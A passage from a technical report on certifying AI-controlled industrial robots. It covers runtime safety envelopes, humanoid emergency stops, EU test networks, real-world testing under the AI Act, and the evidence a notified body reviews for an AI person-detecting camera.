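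The development process followed ISO 31000, a general standard for risk management. The team took a list of generic AI risk factors, analysed how each would affect this robot, and chose measures to reduce the remaining risks while the robot is running. These measures, which are self-protecting, self-monitoring or self-checking, form an "AI Safety Envelope" around the planner. The project summary does not name individual measures, but plausible examples are rejecting a position reading that jumps by a metre between two images, detecting situations unlike those in training, and checking a planned path for collisions before the arm follows it.

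The team then ran 10,000 scenarios in Webots, a robot simulator, and recorded how many ended safely and how many completed the task. Each measure increased the share of safe scenarios, and the full envelope increased it more than any single measure, which suggests that the measures address different weaknesses. The envelope sometimes intervened when the planner would have finished safely without it. Fraunhofer IKS considers the resulting loss of productivity acceptable.

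The summary gives no percentages, so readers cannot tell what share of the collisions the envelope prevented. The project's conference paper, *Architectural Mitigation of Control AI Risk Factors for Safe Human-Robot-Collaboration* (Kreutz, Beck and colleagues, 2026), describes the measures as effective and notes that research on safety architectures for learned control is sparse.

Even if none of the 10,000 scenarios had ended in a collision, the 3/n rule would have shown only that the collision rate was below 3 in 10,000. If a worker enters 12 times an hour, that allows 3.6 × 10⁻³ dangerous failures per hour, which is too many even for PL a. The experiment is a good way to compare safeguards, but a manufacturer that wanted a performance level would do better to base its claim on one conventional part of the envelope, such as a separation check, and treat the rest as extra protection.

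### A robot that falls when the power goes off

All the designs so far assume that a stopped robot is safe. Cutting the power puts an ordinary machine into a safe state. A fixed arm, for example, has brakes that bring it to rest. But a robot walking on two legs falls over without power, because it has to keep calculating and driving its motors to stand still. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, an August 2026 feasibility study from Siemens, calls this the fail-passive gap.

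The researchers had a Unitree G1 EDU humanoid carry a one-inch cube between two stations in a work area of about 3 by 1.5 metres. A conveyor encloses most of the area, and a light curtain guards the open side. When someone interrupts the curtain or presses the emergency stop, a safety controller sends a stop command over a wireless link using PROFIsafe, a protocol that detects lost and corrupted messages. Software on the robot passes the command to the balancing policy, the control program that keeps the robot upright. The robot then stops and stands still until an operator resets the system.

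On humanoids, the balancing policy is usually a trained neural network. The G1's policy is proprietary, and its failure rate is unknown. On a fixed arm, the limiter can take control away from the learned program. On the G1, it can only send the balancing policy a different command, so the stop depends on the policy working correctly.

In a Siemens example of a conventional emergency stop, the whole chain has a PFH_D of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹, including 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ from the two contactors that cut the power. The humanoid has no contactors and no equivalent figure, so engineers can calculate a PFH_D for the light curtain and the safety controller but not for the complete stop.

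The study breaks down the time to a standstill as follows.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain responds | 11 ms |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms |
| Safety controller processes it | 15–40 ms |
| Wireless link transmits the command | 30–39 ms normally, up to 192 ms |
| Robot receives it | 5–20 ms |
| Robot reaches a balanced standstill | 300–1,000 ms |

The 192 milliseconds is the limit for a watchdog, a timer that triggers a stop if messages fail to arrive. The study gives a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, but the slowest times add up to that only if the wireless delay is normal. Using the watchdog limit instead brings the total to 1.27 seconds. A person walks about 2 metres in that time, which is further than the shorter side of the work area, and the robot may also be walking towards the person.

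Stopping a walking robot too abruptly can make it fall, so a faster stop is not always safer. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to finish the step before it can stand still.

Only one reliability test has results so far. The researchers interrupted communication in four ways, such as switching off the wireless access point, and tried each three times. The robot reached a stable stand in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. Twelve successes are encouraging, but at 95% confidence the rate of falls could still be as high as 22%.

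The study claims no performance level for the complete system. Its stated limitations include a robot computer that is not safety-rated, a single work area and a single task. The researchers left the rate of needless stops, the effect of lost data packets and the stopping distance at different speeds for a follow-up study. They also excluded the robot's own LiDAR-based obstacle stop from the safety argument, because nobody has established its performance level or independence.

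They tentatively compare the standing halt to stop category 1, in which a machine brakes under power and then switches the power off. But a robot that stays powered to keep its balance seems closer to category 2, which IEC 60204-1, the standard on machines' electrical equipment, does not accept for an emergency stop.

One proposed remedy is a learned monitor that predicts whether the robot can still stop safely and intervenes before that becomes impossible. This could reduce the risk but would not by itself provide a certifiable failure rate. Keeping people out of reach of a falling robot could help more, because the safety controller could then simply cut the power. For a robot 1.3 metres tall that takes a second to hit the floor, the light curtain would have to stand roughly 3 metres from its feet, and each stop might damage the robot.

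### Needless stops and hazards outside the limits

Needless stops waste a lot of time in the humanoid cell because an operator has to reset the cell after each one. If there are six false alarms an hour and each takes a minute to clear, the cell loses a tenth of its working time. With the same number of alarms, an arm that brakes and resumes by itself within three seconds loses only half a per cent.

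Many needless slowdowns come from worst-case assumptions. Thumm and colleagues point out that most force-limiting methods treat contact as always possible, so the robot moves slowly even when the nearest person is far away. The robot could move faster with better information about where people are, but the manufacturer would then have to prove that this information is reliable.

Training the planner with the limiter switched on avoids that problem. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, the filter intervenes during training, and the planner learns strategies that avoid unnecessary interventions. Thumm and Althoff also found that their planner learned better with the limiter on, because fewer training runs ended in collisions. With a conventional limiter, this training improves output without reducing safety, since the safety proof does not depend on the planner.

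A limiter that keeps the robot safe may also prevent it from finishing its task. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* notes that earlier work on runtime filters mainly addresses local safety, such as avoiding a collision, rather than whether the whole task is still possible. For example, if a worker stands beside the parts bin all morning, a planner that keeps proposing the same path will keep triggering the same stop.

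The limits do not address some other hazards. A planner can open the gripper and drop a three-kilogram blank on someone's foot while the arm is well within its permitted speed and space. It can also pick a blank that is too long for the drilling machine, so that the end whips round when the drill starts. The fallback of stopping the arm can also cause harm. Thumm and Althoff let the arm brake as hard as its manufacturer allows, and a gripper that holds a part securely in normal movement may lose it in such a stop. According to the Siemens study, an interruption during handling may also leave the workpiece in an undefined state.

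The designer has to find these hazards in the risk assessment and add a check for each. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) covers a robot that could cause a short circuit by bridging two battery terminals. A limit on speed or on distance from people would not prevent this, so the paper adds a filter based on the geometry of the work cell and leaves the learned policy unchanged. For the drilling machine, a length sensor at the clamp could reject the wrong blank, and a tray under the arm's path could catch a dropped one.

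### How ready large robot models are

Such checks become harder to list when one model can do many different jobs. Robotic foundation models are large models trained on varied data, which users can adapt to new tasks and robots with little extra work. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) assessed 324 of them for industrial use. The researchers, two of whom work at Siemens, derived eleven areas of demand and 149 criteria from the literature on industrial robots, with 18 of the criteria covering safety and compliance. They used the language model GPT-5.1 to make the resulting 48,276 decisions, giving it one paper and one criterion at a time and instructing it to answer "no" if the evidence was unclear.

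The best model, Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5, met 12% of the criteria. The table shows results for some of the areas.

| Area | Models meeting at least one criterion | Average share of criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptability | 75.6% | 8.9% |
| Benchmarking | 75.3% | 9.9% |
| Robustness and reliability | 17.2% | 1.6% |
| Working with people | 5.2% | 0.7% |
| Real-time performance | 4.9% | 0.5% |
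| Safety and compliance | 3.4% | 0.3% |

Only 11 of the 324 models met any safety criterion. About 81% of the papers contained something relevant to real-time safety, but only one model met the real-time safety criterion.

To check GPT-5.1's ratings, an expert independently rated three of the models and agreed with it on 96.6% of 447 decisions. However, the expert found only 31 criteria met, so a rater that always answered "no" would have agreed 93% of the time. GPT-5.1 missed 7 of the 31. For Gemini Robotics 1.5, both counted 18 criteria as met, so the top score seems sound. The counts leave out models published after the literature search ended on 30 October 2025.

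The low safety scores matter less when a conventional limiter constrains the model, because the surrounding system can meet several of the criteria, such as those for independent safety mechanisms and permanent safety logs. Kube and colleagues recommend layered systems in which engineers can test the safety layer separately. But one criterion requires a system to reject dangerous commands, such as "grab knife and throw". A limiter that monitors only the arm's speed and position would let the robot pick up the knife, and would prevent the throw only if the arm moved too fast or left its permitted space.

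## The AI-MATTERS test network: simulation, laboratory and pilot line

However the robot arm is kept safe, someone eventually has to test the whole machine, and many small manufacturers have no robot cell to spare. AI-MATTERS, a publicly funded network of test sites for AI in manufacturing, lets them use one. Fraunhofer IPA's *AI-MATTERS as an innovation driver for AI in the European manufacturing sector* puts its budget at 60 million euros, half from the EU and half from the participating member states, and counts 25 institutions in eight countries. The project runs from January 2023 to December 2027, according to *AI-MATTERS* by ARENA2036, a Stuttgart research campus that is one of the sites. Similar networks exist for health, farming and food, and cities.

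### What a company brings and what it gets

The Danish Technological Institute's *AI-MATTERS* describes three kinds of service. A study estimates whether AI would pay off in a particular factory, without physical tests. A test measures the properties of a new technology in a generic manufacturing setting and ends with a "certification or suitability report". An experiment starts from one customer's requirements and ends with a report on possible solutions and their advantages and drawbacks. A supplier with a product to test, such as a person-detecting camera, would probably buy a test, while a factory that wants to replace a light curtain would buy an experiment.

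AI-MATTERS offers 325 services, according to its slides, *AI MATTERS Discover the EU project*, including trials of mobile robots in a Czech hall with precise optical tracking. Prices depend on company size. *AI-Matters*, from Reply, an Italian partner, mentions discounts of up to 100%.

Services in the sister networks illustrate the work involved. In agrifoodTEF's *Testing for safety in alignment with relevant legislation*, a safety test for farming software, the customer helps define the relevant rules and gives access to the software under a confidentiality agreement. The work takes about 16 weeks and produces reports on test cases and compliance. In the health network, an evaluation listed by the Berlin hospital Charité takes around two months and includes a check of the quality of the test data. A camera maker would do well to request the same check.

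### Why a suitability report is not a certificate

A suitability report describes how a product performed in specific tests. The network's coordinator, quoted by the Italian research institute Fondazione Bruno Kessler, says providers can find out whether their products "meet the customer needs". An EU type-examination certificate instead confirms that a product meets legal requirements. Only a notified body can issue this certificate, and a manufacturer that needs a notified body cannot use a test site's report instead.

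The network's partners blur this difference. Fraunhofer IPA writes that companies can "test and certify" components at the sites, and the French testing laboratory LNE says that such services can lead to CE marking. The services can help, because the manufacturer may add the test report to its technical documentation, but the notified body decides how much weight to give it. A test in a generic setting may be weak evidence of how a component will perform in a dusty hall with glare on the floor.

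The Danish Technological Institute both belongs to the network and carries out type examinations, so a customer should ask whether it is buying a network service or a type examination. The Machinery Regulation bars notified bodies from consultancy that conflicts with their independence. A company that wants help with its design may therefore need a different organisation to certify the result.

### Two documented projects

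CASP, which makes production-planning software, used the network to test an AI module that divides tasks among several robots and plans their movements. Futurium's *From Testing to Deployment*, on a European Commission website, reports that the time needed to reconfigure the robots fell from one or two months to 5.5 hours for minor adjustments. The module used 85% of the available resources and reached 96% accuracy in motion planning. Collision avoidance and system uptime were both 100%.

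These results are useful to a factory manager but of little use to a safety assessor. Futurium does not give the number of runs or hours. Thirty runs without a collision would still be compatible with a true collision rate of almost 10%, and 300 runs with a rate of 1%. The collision figure also concerns coordination between robots, so it does not show that the robots would avoid people. It is also unclear whether the previous time of one or two months applied to minor adjustments as well.

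Fondazione Bruno Kessler's *AI for manufacturing* (2026) describes the second project, carried out with Robotizr, whose platform makes industrial robots easier to program. The institute applied formal verification, which uses mathematical reasoning to check whether software can ever break a stated rule. For example, the method could show that no sequence of commands opens a gripper while the arm is moving. The institute reports that the platform can prevent operating errors, but publishes no figures. Formal verification suits software that people have written, such as a conventional limiter around a learned planner, but is much less help with a person detector, which has no written rule to check.

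### Six stages of hybrid testing

Hybrid testing combines simulation, laboratory hardware and supervised trials on a production line. The table shows one sensible order for testing the overhead camera and robot arm from the example cell.

| Stage | Faults it can reveal | Faults it cannot reveal | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Missed people in known conditions, such as crouching | Anything that depends on how the robot and the worker react to each other | Miss rate within its limit in every listed condition, with unfamiliar people |
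| Simulation | Wrong decisions in rare or dangerous sequences | Faults caused by whatever the simulator leaves out | No unexplained collision, and good agreement with real runs |
| Real controller, simulated plant | Late or lost signals, overload, unsafe restarts | Faults in lenses, brakes and wiring | A stop within the time limit after every deliberate fault |
| Laboratory cell | Glare, long braking distances, badly mounted cameras | Workers' habits, slow wear, rare events | Measured stopping distances within the calculated ones at the highest speed and load |
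| Pilot line | Trouble with real parts, neighbouring machines and shift routines | Failures too rare to occur during the trial | No unresolved dangerous event, and few needless stops |
| Silent operation on a working line | Situations nobody listed, and how often each situation occurs | People's reactions once the model controls the robot | Enough entries without a miss to support the claimed rate |

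Recorded data are easy to reuse, since engineers can run a new version of the model over a month of old video in a night or two. But the worker in the video keeps walking the same way even if the new version would have stopped the robot earlier.

In a simulation, the worker and the robot can react to each other. VALU3S's *UC7 Mapping2-88 Eval_SCP_2_Result* describes a simulated cell for taking refrigerators apart. Software varies the refrigerators' shape, size and surface, and it also runs the tests and evaluates the results without an engineer present.

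In the third stage, engineers connect the real safety controller to a computer that simulates the camera, arm and conveyor. CIIRC CTU, the Prague institute behind *AI-MATTERS*, offers a related service called virtual commissioning. The third-stage setup lets engineers unplug a network cable or restart a computer mid-movement without endangering anyone. They can also freeze the camera image. If the camera keeps sending its last picture of an empty floor, the person detector correctly finds nobody in it, and only a separate time-stamp check will stop the arm.

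The laboratory cell adds real light, brakes and a robot arm. agrifoodTEF's *Safety and Regulatory Testing for Agricultural Robotics* offers measurements of mobile robots' stopping distances and response times at various speeds and payloads, and a robot arm needs the same measurements. The machine makes real parts under supervision on the pilot line.

In silent operation, the model only logs its outputs on a working line while a conventional light curtain protects the workers. Comparing the log with the curtain's signals will not reveal whether the model missed a worker who was already kneeling inside the curtain, or whether people would step closer once they noticed that the robot slows down for them. A manufacturer that started silent operation early to find difficult scenes has to repeat it with the version that goes on sale, because only that version's hours count as evidence.

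The network is most useful for the later stages. European Digital Innovation Hubs' *Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs)* puts the facilities at technology readiness levels 6 to 8, roughly from a prototype in realistic surroundings to a finished and tested system. Some sites go beyond the laboratory, and Fondazione Bruno Kessler's *TEF* (2025) advertises trials directly on production lines.

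### Reproducing a real drone flight

A simulated test is useful only to the extent that the simulator matches reality. In the Lugano doctoral thesis *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems*, MazraehKhatiri (2026) started with the log of one real drone flight around a cargo container. A search program then changed the size, position and rotation of a simulated obstacle until the simulated drone flew almost the same path as the real one.

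The thesis measures the difference between the paths partly by the Fréchet distance, roughly the largest gap between two paths when one follows both from start to finish. This distance fell from 6.87 to 1.14 metres from one starting layout, and from 2.25 to 1.05 metres from another. On a second measure of path difference, there was little left to improve, because the best simulated flights scored about 59 to 63 and repeated runs of the same simulation differed by 58.5.

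This is weaker evidence for the simulator than it looks, because the program achieved the match by changing the obstacle and produced ten somewhat different obstacles in ten repetitions. A container of the wrong size could mask an error in the simulated drone's physics. A stricter check would fix the container at its measured size and position, then test whether the simulator predicts a second real flight. A gap of one metre may be fine for a drone in an empty car park, but it would use up most of the 1.26 metres of protective distance in the earlier robot example.

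MazraehKhatiri then used the search program to find dangerous obstacle layouts. In a separate simulated mission, the drone passed a building at a safe distance of 3.36 metres. The program added a second obstacle and moved it around, finding its most dangerous layout after about 37 attempts on average. At six and a half minutes per attempt, the search took about four hours. In the most dangerous layouts, the drone crashed in 25% of runs and came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle in 84%. Because the same layout could produce both a crash and a safe flight, running each scenario only once would often have missed the problem.

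### A four-legged robot and two kinds of score

The Swiss company ANYbotics adopted the method for a four-legged robot that inspects industrial plants. In a pilot study, the search program generated 429 simulated tests designed to make one experimental navigation program fail. The engineers ran a newer program on the same tests, then generated 422 tests against the newer program. A "safety stop" means the robot's own protection halted it before a likely collision.

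| Navigation program | Tests generated against | Reached the goal | Safety stop | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | Older | 40.3% | 42.2% | 17.5% |
| Newer | Older | 71.2% | 7.7% | 21.1% |
| Newer | Newer | 68.3% | 11.1% | 20.6% |

The second row makes the newer program look better than it is, because the search targeted the older one's weaknesses. Comparing the third row with the first is fairer, and the newer program still reaches its goal clearly more often. But the share of other outcomes, which can include timeouts and collisions, rose slightly. A safety assessor would need collisions reported separately, because a robot that stops less often can succeed more often and still hit more things.

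ANYbotics later ran its tests in a faster simulator, which cut the time for 400 scenarios from over four hours to under ten minutes on one laptop. That made many repeated runs practical, and the engineers now report both the average rate of each outcome and the share of scenarios with at least one failure. Suppose two models each run 100 scenarios 20 times. The first collides in all 20 runs of two scenarios, and the second collides in one run of each of 40 scenarios. Both have an average collision rate of 2%, but the share of scenarios with at least one collision is 2% for the first model and 40% for the second. The first probably has a specific fault that engineers can find and fix, while the second is unreliable across many scenarios.

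All these percentages come from simulation, and the thesis has less evidence about how well they carry over to real plants. One of the eight ANYbotics engineers surveyed had never seen a failure that the search had not already found, but field tests of the company's released software had turned up two new types of failure, which the team then set out to reproduce in simulation. The engineers' main worry was perception, because the simulator left out sensor noise and used overly simple obstacles. Detecting people depends entirely on perception, so the results are more encouraging for makers of motion planners than for makers of safety cameras.

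### Measuring the gap with matched scenarios

The comparison suggested earlier for real and simulated dust also works for a whole machine. Suppose engineers move a dummy towards the robot arm along 200 different paths and then reproduce each approach in simulation. The arm stops too late in ten real runs and in ten simulated ones, so the average failure rate is 5% in both. The individual results could nevertheless look like this:

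| | Too late in simulation | In time in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Too late in the laboratory | 2 | 8 |
| In time in the laboratory | 8 | 182 |

The simulator reproduced only two of the ten real failures. The other eight, in the top right cell, are dangerous because a manufacturer that relied on simulation would have passed them. The eight cases in the bottom left cell only waste time. Engineers should look for what the dangerous cases have in common, such as a reflective floor, and either model it or test those cases in the laboratory.

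Even if the simulator had reproduced all ten real failures, it might still miss up to 26% of such failures, at 95% confidence. Engineers should also repeat some approaches several times in the laboratory, because a real arm and camera do not behave identically in every run either.

### What 80,000 clean hours prove

Suppose a manufacturer installs 20 pilot units and runs each for 4,000 hours without a dangerous failure. By the 3/n rule, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is

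$$\frac{-\ln 0.05}{20\times 4{,}000}\approx 3.7\times10^{-5}\text{ per hour}.$$

This limit is within the range of PL a, but about 37 times too high for PL d. To reach PL d in the same way, the manufacturer would need about 750 units, or would have to run 20 units continuously for 17 years. If it updates the software halfway through the 80,000 hours, only the second 40,000 clearly count, and the limit doubles.

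The calculation also assumes that engineers would have noticed every failure. In silent operation they should count every missed person as a failure, even if the arm was at the other end of its path, because a worker is seldom in danger when a miss happens. They cannot watch 80,000 hours of video, so they need a second sensor or software to pick out the moments worth checking. MazraehKhatiri built such software for drones, training it on normal flights to recognise erratic steering commands. In simulated flights, up to 96% of its alarms were correct, and some came 50 seconds before the drone got into danger. But at least 11% of the dangerous moments came without erratic steering beforehand, and a person detector that wrongly reports an empty floor with high confidence would give no such sign either.

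### Why edge-case trials need their own account

Pilot hours contain few edge cases, so engineers stage them. Suppose workers enter the area 12 times an hour, or 960,000 times in 80,000 pilot hours, and one entry in 100,000 involves a worker crouching behind a large carton. The pilot units will encounter this situation about ten times. If the model misses such a worker 5% of the time, there is still about a 60% chance that it misses none of them during the pilot.

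In 1,000 staged entries of the same kind, the model would miss about 50, making the weakness obvious on the first day. Combining these trials with the ordinary ones would distort the estimated miss rate, because workers crouch far more often in the staged trials than in the factory. Fifty misses in 961,000 entries, at 12 entries an hour, would give 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ misses per hour, which is about a hundred times too high. Adding thousands of easy staged entries would make the estimate too low.

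The correct calculation weights each situation k by how often it occurs:

$$\text{misses per hour}=\sum_k r_k\,p_k,$$

where r_k is the number of such entries per hour and p_k is the probability of a miss. Staged trials are the best way to estimate p_k, and silent operation is the best way to estimate r_k. For the crouching worker, the result is 12 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.05 = 6 × 10⁻⁶ misses per hour. If every miss were dangerous, this one situation would use up six times the whole PL d budget, in a product with 80,000 clean hours behind it.

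Both numbers are uncertain, because the estimate of r_k may come from only ten observed entries and the estimate of p_k comes from staged behaviour. The sum also leaves out situations nobody has thought of, for which the manufacturer still depends on ordinary hours.

### Protecting workers during trials

In the laboratory, a dummy should take the worker's place until the measured stopping distances agree with the calculated ones. On the pilot line, a certified safeguard that the model cannot override has to stay in control. A supervisor with an emergency stop button is not enough, because if the supervisor takes one second to react and the arm moves at 1 metre per second, the arm travels a metre before it begins to brake.

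A light curtain in its usual place prevents tests of how the robot works near people. One compromise is to move the protection closer to the arm, for example with a laser scanner that monitors a small protective field, and run the arm slowly enough to stop within that field. Workers also need to know that a camera in silent operation does not protect them yet.

The Machinery Regulation exempts machinery built for research and temporary use in laboratories, but not a pilot machine in a customer's factory. The EU's 2026 amendment therefore created a route for trials there.

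### Article 60a of the AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 60a* lets member states permit tests of high-risk AI in machinery under real-world conditions before the product goes on sale. The tests must check the AI against the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. To allow them, a state must adopt a framework and notify the Commission before putting it into practice. The original proposal would have relied instead on written agreements between interested states and the Commission, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission proposes expansion of AI regulatory sandboxes and real world testing*.

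Each framework must require a test plan that the manufacturer agrees with the responsible authority. It must also adopt most of the safeguards in the EU AI Act's *Article 60*, which covers real-world tests of other high-risk systems:

- A test may last six months, with one extension of up to six more.
- Participants must give informed consent, and may withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering a disadvantage.
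- Qualified people must oversee the test, and authorities may inspect it unannounced.
- After a serious incident, the manufacturer must report it and remove the danger at once, or else suspend or end the test.
- The manufacturer is liable for damage under the applicable law.

Consent is a weak protection in a factory. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61* reproduces the rule that participants must first receive clear information about the test's nature, aims and possible inconvenience. But an employee may find it hard to refuse a trial the employer has already agreed to, whatever the law says about disadvantages for refusing. The employer would have to offer equivalent work elsewhere for the choice to be real.

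Article 60a also omits Article 60's condition that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's outputs, perhaps because a blow from a robot arm cannot be reversed. But outputs can still be disregarded if an independent safeguard overrides a false report that nobody is present. A state would be wise to require this in its framework, and could do so under the general duty to ensure a high level of protection.

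The time limit also affects the pilot example. Running day and night, a unit collects 4,000 hours in five and a half months. On a single shift, it needs about two years, twice the longest permitted test. Silent operation may not need Article 60a, since the model does not yet perform its safety function, but the wording is unclear. It is also unclear how far a test machine may depart from the Machinery Regulation. The article requires tests to comply with that regulation, but the regulation's requirements must not get in the way where this is necessary to make the test possible.

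Machinery makers have few other options under the AI Act. The test network can support regulatory sandboxes, in which an authority supervises the development and testing of a new system. But under the European Union's amendment, the sandbox rules apply to high-risk AI in machinery only after the Commission makes the planned additions to Annex III.

No member state's framework under Article 60a appears to be public as of early December 2026. One may still exist, because states must notify the Commission but the article does not require them to publish anything.

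## Type examination of an AI safety camera: the evidence a certifier reviews

Before putting a safety camera on the market, its maker must submit the test results, with much other evidence, to a notified body that can refuse a certificate. The Danish Technological Institute carries out such examinations and gives a camera that detects people around robots as its example. This section follows a camera of that kind, which hangs above a robot arm and contains a frozen neural network. Its maker sells it with a small laser scanner that stops the arm if anybody gets very close. The maker, its figures and its test results are invented for illustration, but the certifier and the legal procedure are real.

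The certifier is Dancert, the Danish Technological Institute's certification body. According to the institute's *Type examination of machinery*, Dancert is notified body number 1073, and that number would follow the CE marking on each camera. Dancert's scope currently includes both ML entries in Part A of Annex I, but not point 15 of Part B, which covers devices that detect people. Under the institute's wide definition of "self-evolving", the camera falls under Part A and Dancert can examine it. If a court adopted the narrow definition, the camera would move to point 15. A cautious maker would ask which entry the certificate will rely on, or choose a body that also covers point 15.

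### Three routes to the CE marking

A product in Part A can reach the market by any of three routes.

| Route | What the notified body examines | Who checks each product made |
|---|---|---|
| EU type-examination, then internal production control (modules B and C) | The technical file and a representative specimen | The maker |
| Full quality assurance (module H) | The maker's quality system for design, production and testing, and the file for one model in each category | The maker, under regular audits and possible surprise visits |
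| Unit verification (module G) | The individual product and its file | The notified body |

Unit verification suits a one-off robot cell. The camera maker plans to sell 500 identical cameras a year, so it chooses type-examination. Full quality assurance suits a company with many models or frequent new versions. Under that route, the notified body mainly judges whether the company's procedures would reveal an unsafe network. It may test products during a surprise visit but does not have to. Dancert offers type-examination and unit verification. The German testing company TÜV SÜD, which announced that it was the first notified body under the new regulation, offers all three routes.

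Locherer and colleagues add a step under the AI Act to each route, in which the notified body has access to the training data and the model and can ask for more evidence or for retraining. Since the 2026 amendment, the AI Act's article on conformity assessment no longer applies to machinery, so this step is obsolete.

The notified body's explicit right to see the training data may not return in 2028. The European Union's amendment lists the AI Act provisions that the Commission must reflect in the Machinery Regulation, but omits the article on assessment. In practice, Dancert can refuse to certify a camera whose data it has not seen, so the maker will probably have to show it the data anyway. Locherer and colleagues also write that the AI Act requires a quality management system whichever route the maker takes. For now, only module H requires an approved quality system.

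### What the technical file contains

Annex IV of the European Union's Machinery Regulation lists the contents of the technical file. The maker must keep the file for at least ten years after the product goes on sale.

| Point in Annex IV, Part A | Required content | In the camera's file (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Full description and intended use | Indoor use above one robot arm, mounted 4 to 6 metres high |
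| (b) | Risk assessment, protective measures and remaining risks | Missed workers, late stops, dirty lens |
| (c), (d) | Drawings and circuit diagrams, with explanations | Camera, computer, scanner and stop output |
| (e), (f) | Harmonised standards used, and other specifications where those leave gaps | ISO 13849-1 for the hardware, TR 5469 for the network |
| (g) | Reports on calculations, tests and inspections | PFH_D calculation, miss rates for each posture |
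| (h), (l) | Measures that keep production true to the design | Check that every camera contains the approved network |
| (i) | Instructions for use | Limits on light and dust, lens cleaning |
| (j), (k) | Declarations for built-in products, where appropriate | Declaration for the laser scanner |
| (m) | Source code or programming logic of safety software, if an authority needs it to check conformity | Stop logic and the program that runs the network |
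| (n) | Description of the system, its data and its testing, if sensor data control safety-related operations | Who appears in the training and test images, and known weaknesses |
| (o) | Tests of whether the product can be assembled and put into service safely | Trial installations at two plants |

Point (n) comes closest to a rule about machine learning. It requires the maker to describe the "general characteristics, capabilities and limitations" of the system and of its data, development, testing and validation processes. This duty applies to a frozen camera however the disputed word "self-evolving" is read. But the description need only be general and given "where appropriate", and point (n) sets no minimum for the data, so a maker could write one page about its training images and argue that it had complied. An examiner is likely to learn more from the test reports under point (g).

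Point (m) fits a neural network badly because the regulation defines source code as program text that people can understand, while a network's behaviour comes from its weights, the millions of numbers that training sets. An authority could ask for the "programming logic" instead, but nobody can read that from the weights either. The maker should therefore archive the weights, training data and training program for every version it sells, so that investigators can reproduce the network's outputs after an accident.

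### How the examiners test the camera

The maker applies to one notified body and declares that it has not applied to another. Dancert offers an initial review to find gaps before the formal examination, and lists weak risk assessments and design documents among the usual problems. The examiners then study the file, check that the specimen matches it and run tests. Where the maker has not used a harmonised standard, they must decide whether its own solution meets the essential requirements. They have little to base that decision on for the network, because guidance on AI was still pending at the European Commission's expert meeting in April 2026.

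Examiners of conventional sensors use fixed tests, such as checking whether a sensor detects a black cylinder. The result also applies to a leg because the sensor responds to both through the same physics. A network, however, can learn to recognise the cylinder without getting better at recognising legs. Locherer and colleagues warn that a network could memorise an entire test catalogue. Among other remedies, they suggest that certifiers create their own representative test data and keep them secret. Published principles exist for some products, such as DGUV Test's *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026), but those are for mobile machinery, and this camera hangs above a fixed robot.

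A secret test can be useful even if it is small. Suppose the maker states that the network misses one crouching worker in 1,000, and the examiners stage 300 crouching entries and count three misses. If the maker's figure were right, the probability of three or more misses would be only about 0.4%. If the examiners counted no misses, they could conclude from the 3/n rule only that the miss rate is below 1%, which would not confirm the maker's figure. A few days of testing can therefore refute a false claim, but the examiners have to rely on the maker's much larger tests for evidence that the stated rate is correct.

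Dancert writes an evaluation report at the end of the examination. It may release the report only with the maker's agreement, except where its duties to the authority that designated it require disclosure. A factory that buys the camera has no automatic right to read why the examiners accepted the network, so it should make access to the report a condition of purchase.

### What the camera has to record

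Annex III requires data on safety-related decisions to be "retained for one year after its collection". The year runs separately for each record, so on 3 March 2028 the camera's system may delete a decision it recorded on 3 March 2027. The log of safety software versions must be kept for five years after each upload. An authority investigating an accident 14 months later can therefore still find out which network the camera used, but perhaps not the network's output.

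The duty applies only if the machine or product has self-evolving behaviour and is also "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". A camera that always does the same thing may not meet the second condition, even on the wide reading. Its maker would still be wise to keep a log, since a basic one costs little.

The regulation does not list which data to record. At ten decisions a second, the camera makes about 315 million a year. Logging the time, the output and the network's confidence in 100 bytes per decision would take 32 gigabytes a year, which fits on a memory card. Such a log can show that the network reported nobody at 10:42, but not whether somebody was there. Storing every image at 100 kilobytes would show that too, but it would take 32 terabytes a year and keep employees under permanent video surveillance. The maker could instead save a short clip whenever the scanner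 detects somebody the camera has not reported.

Annex III reserves these records for authorities that check conformity, so on a strict reading the maker needs a separate agreement with the factory before using the clips for training.

### A compact assurance argument

The file presents the evidence point by point, so an examiner still has to work out why the evidence as a whole shows that the camera is safe. An assurance argument provides that reasoning. It starts with a top claim about safety and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Wolny and colleagues stress that each step can depend on assumptions, and that the smaller claims support the larger one only if those assumptions are true.

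The top claim for the camera is that, within its stated conditions of use, the camera and scanner together have fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour, the limit for PL d. All figures in the table are illustrative.

| Part | Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | PL d allows the network to miss a person completely at most once in 50,000 hours | Risk assessment and the calculation below | Workers enter no more than 12 times an hour |
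| Data | The test images cover every listed condition and show nobody from the training images | Coverage table, and a second team's check of the labels | Customers' workers resemble the people in the images |
| Model | Network version 1.0 stays within the limit | 150,000 hours of silent operation without a complete miss | The sensor that checked the network would have revealed any miss |
| Integration | The scanner catches 99 of every 100 people the network misses, and the arm stops in time | 300 staged entries of the hardest kinds, all caught, and measured stopping distances | Dust or mist does not blind both sensors |
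| Operation | The factory keeps the camera within its conditions of use | Automatic lens check and installation record | Nobody moves the camera or the arm without a new check |

If the hardware uses 6 × 10⁻⁷ of the PL d budget, as in the earlier example, the total is

$$6\times10^{-7} + \frac{1}{50{,}000}\times 0.01 = 8\times10^{-7}\text{ per hour}.$$

An examiner has reason to question the 99% figure for the scanner. If the scanner caught only 98 of every 100 people the network misses, the total would be 10⁻⁶ and the camera would no longer qualify for PL d. The 300 staged entries are only just enough to support the 99% figure, and only for the conditions the maker staged. The examiner could start by asking about coolant mist. The two test results hold with 95% confidence each, which guarantees only 90% confidence that both hold.

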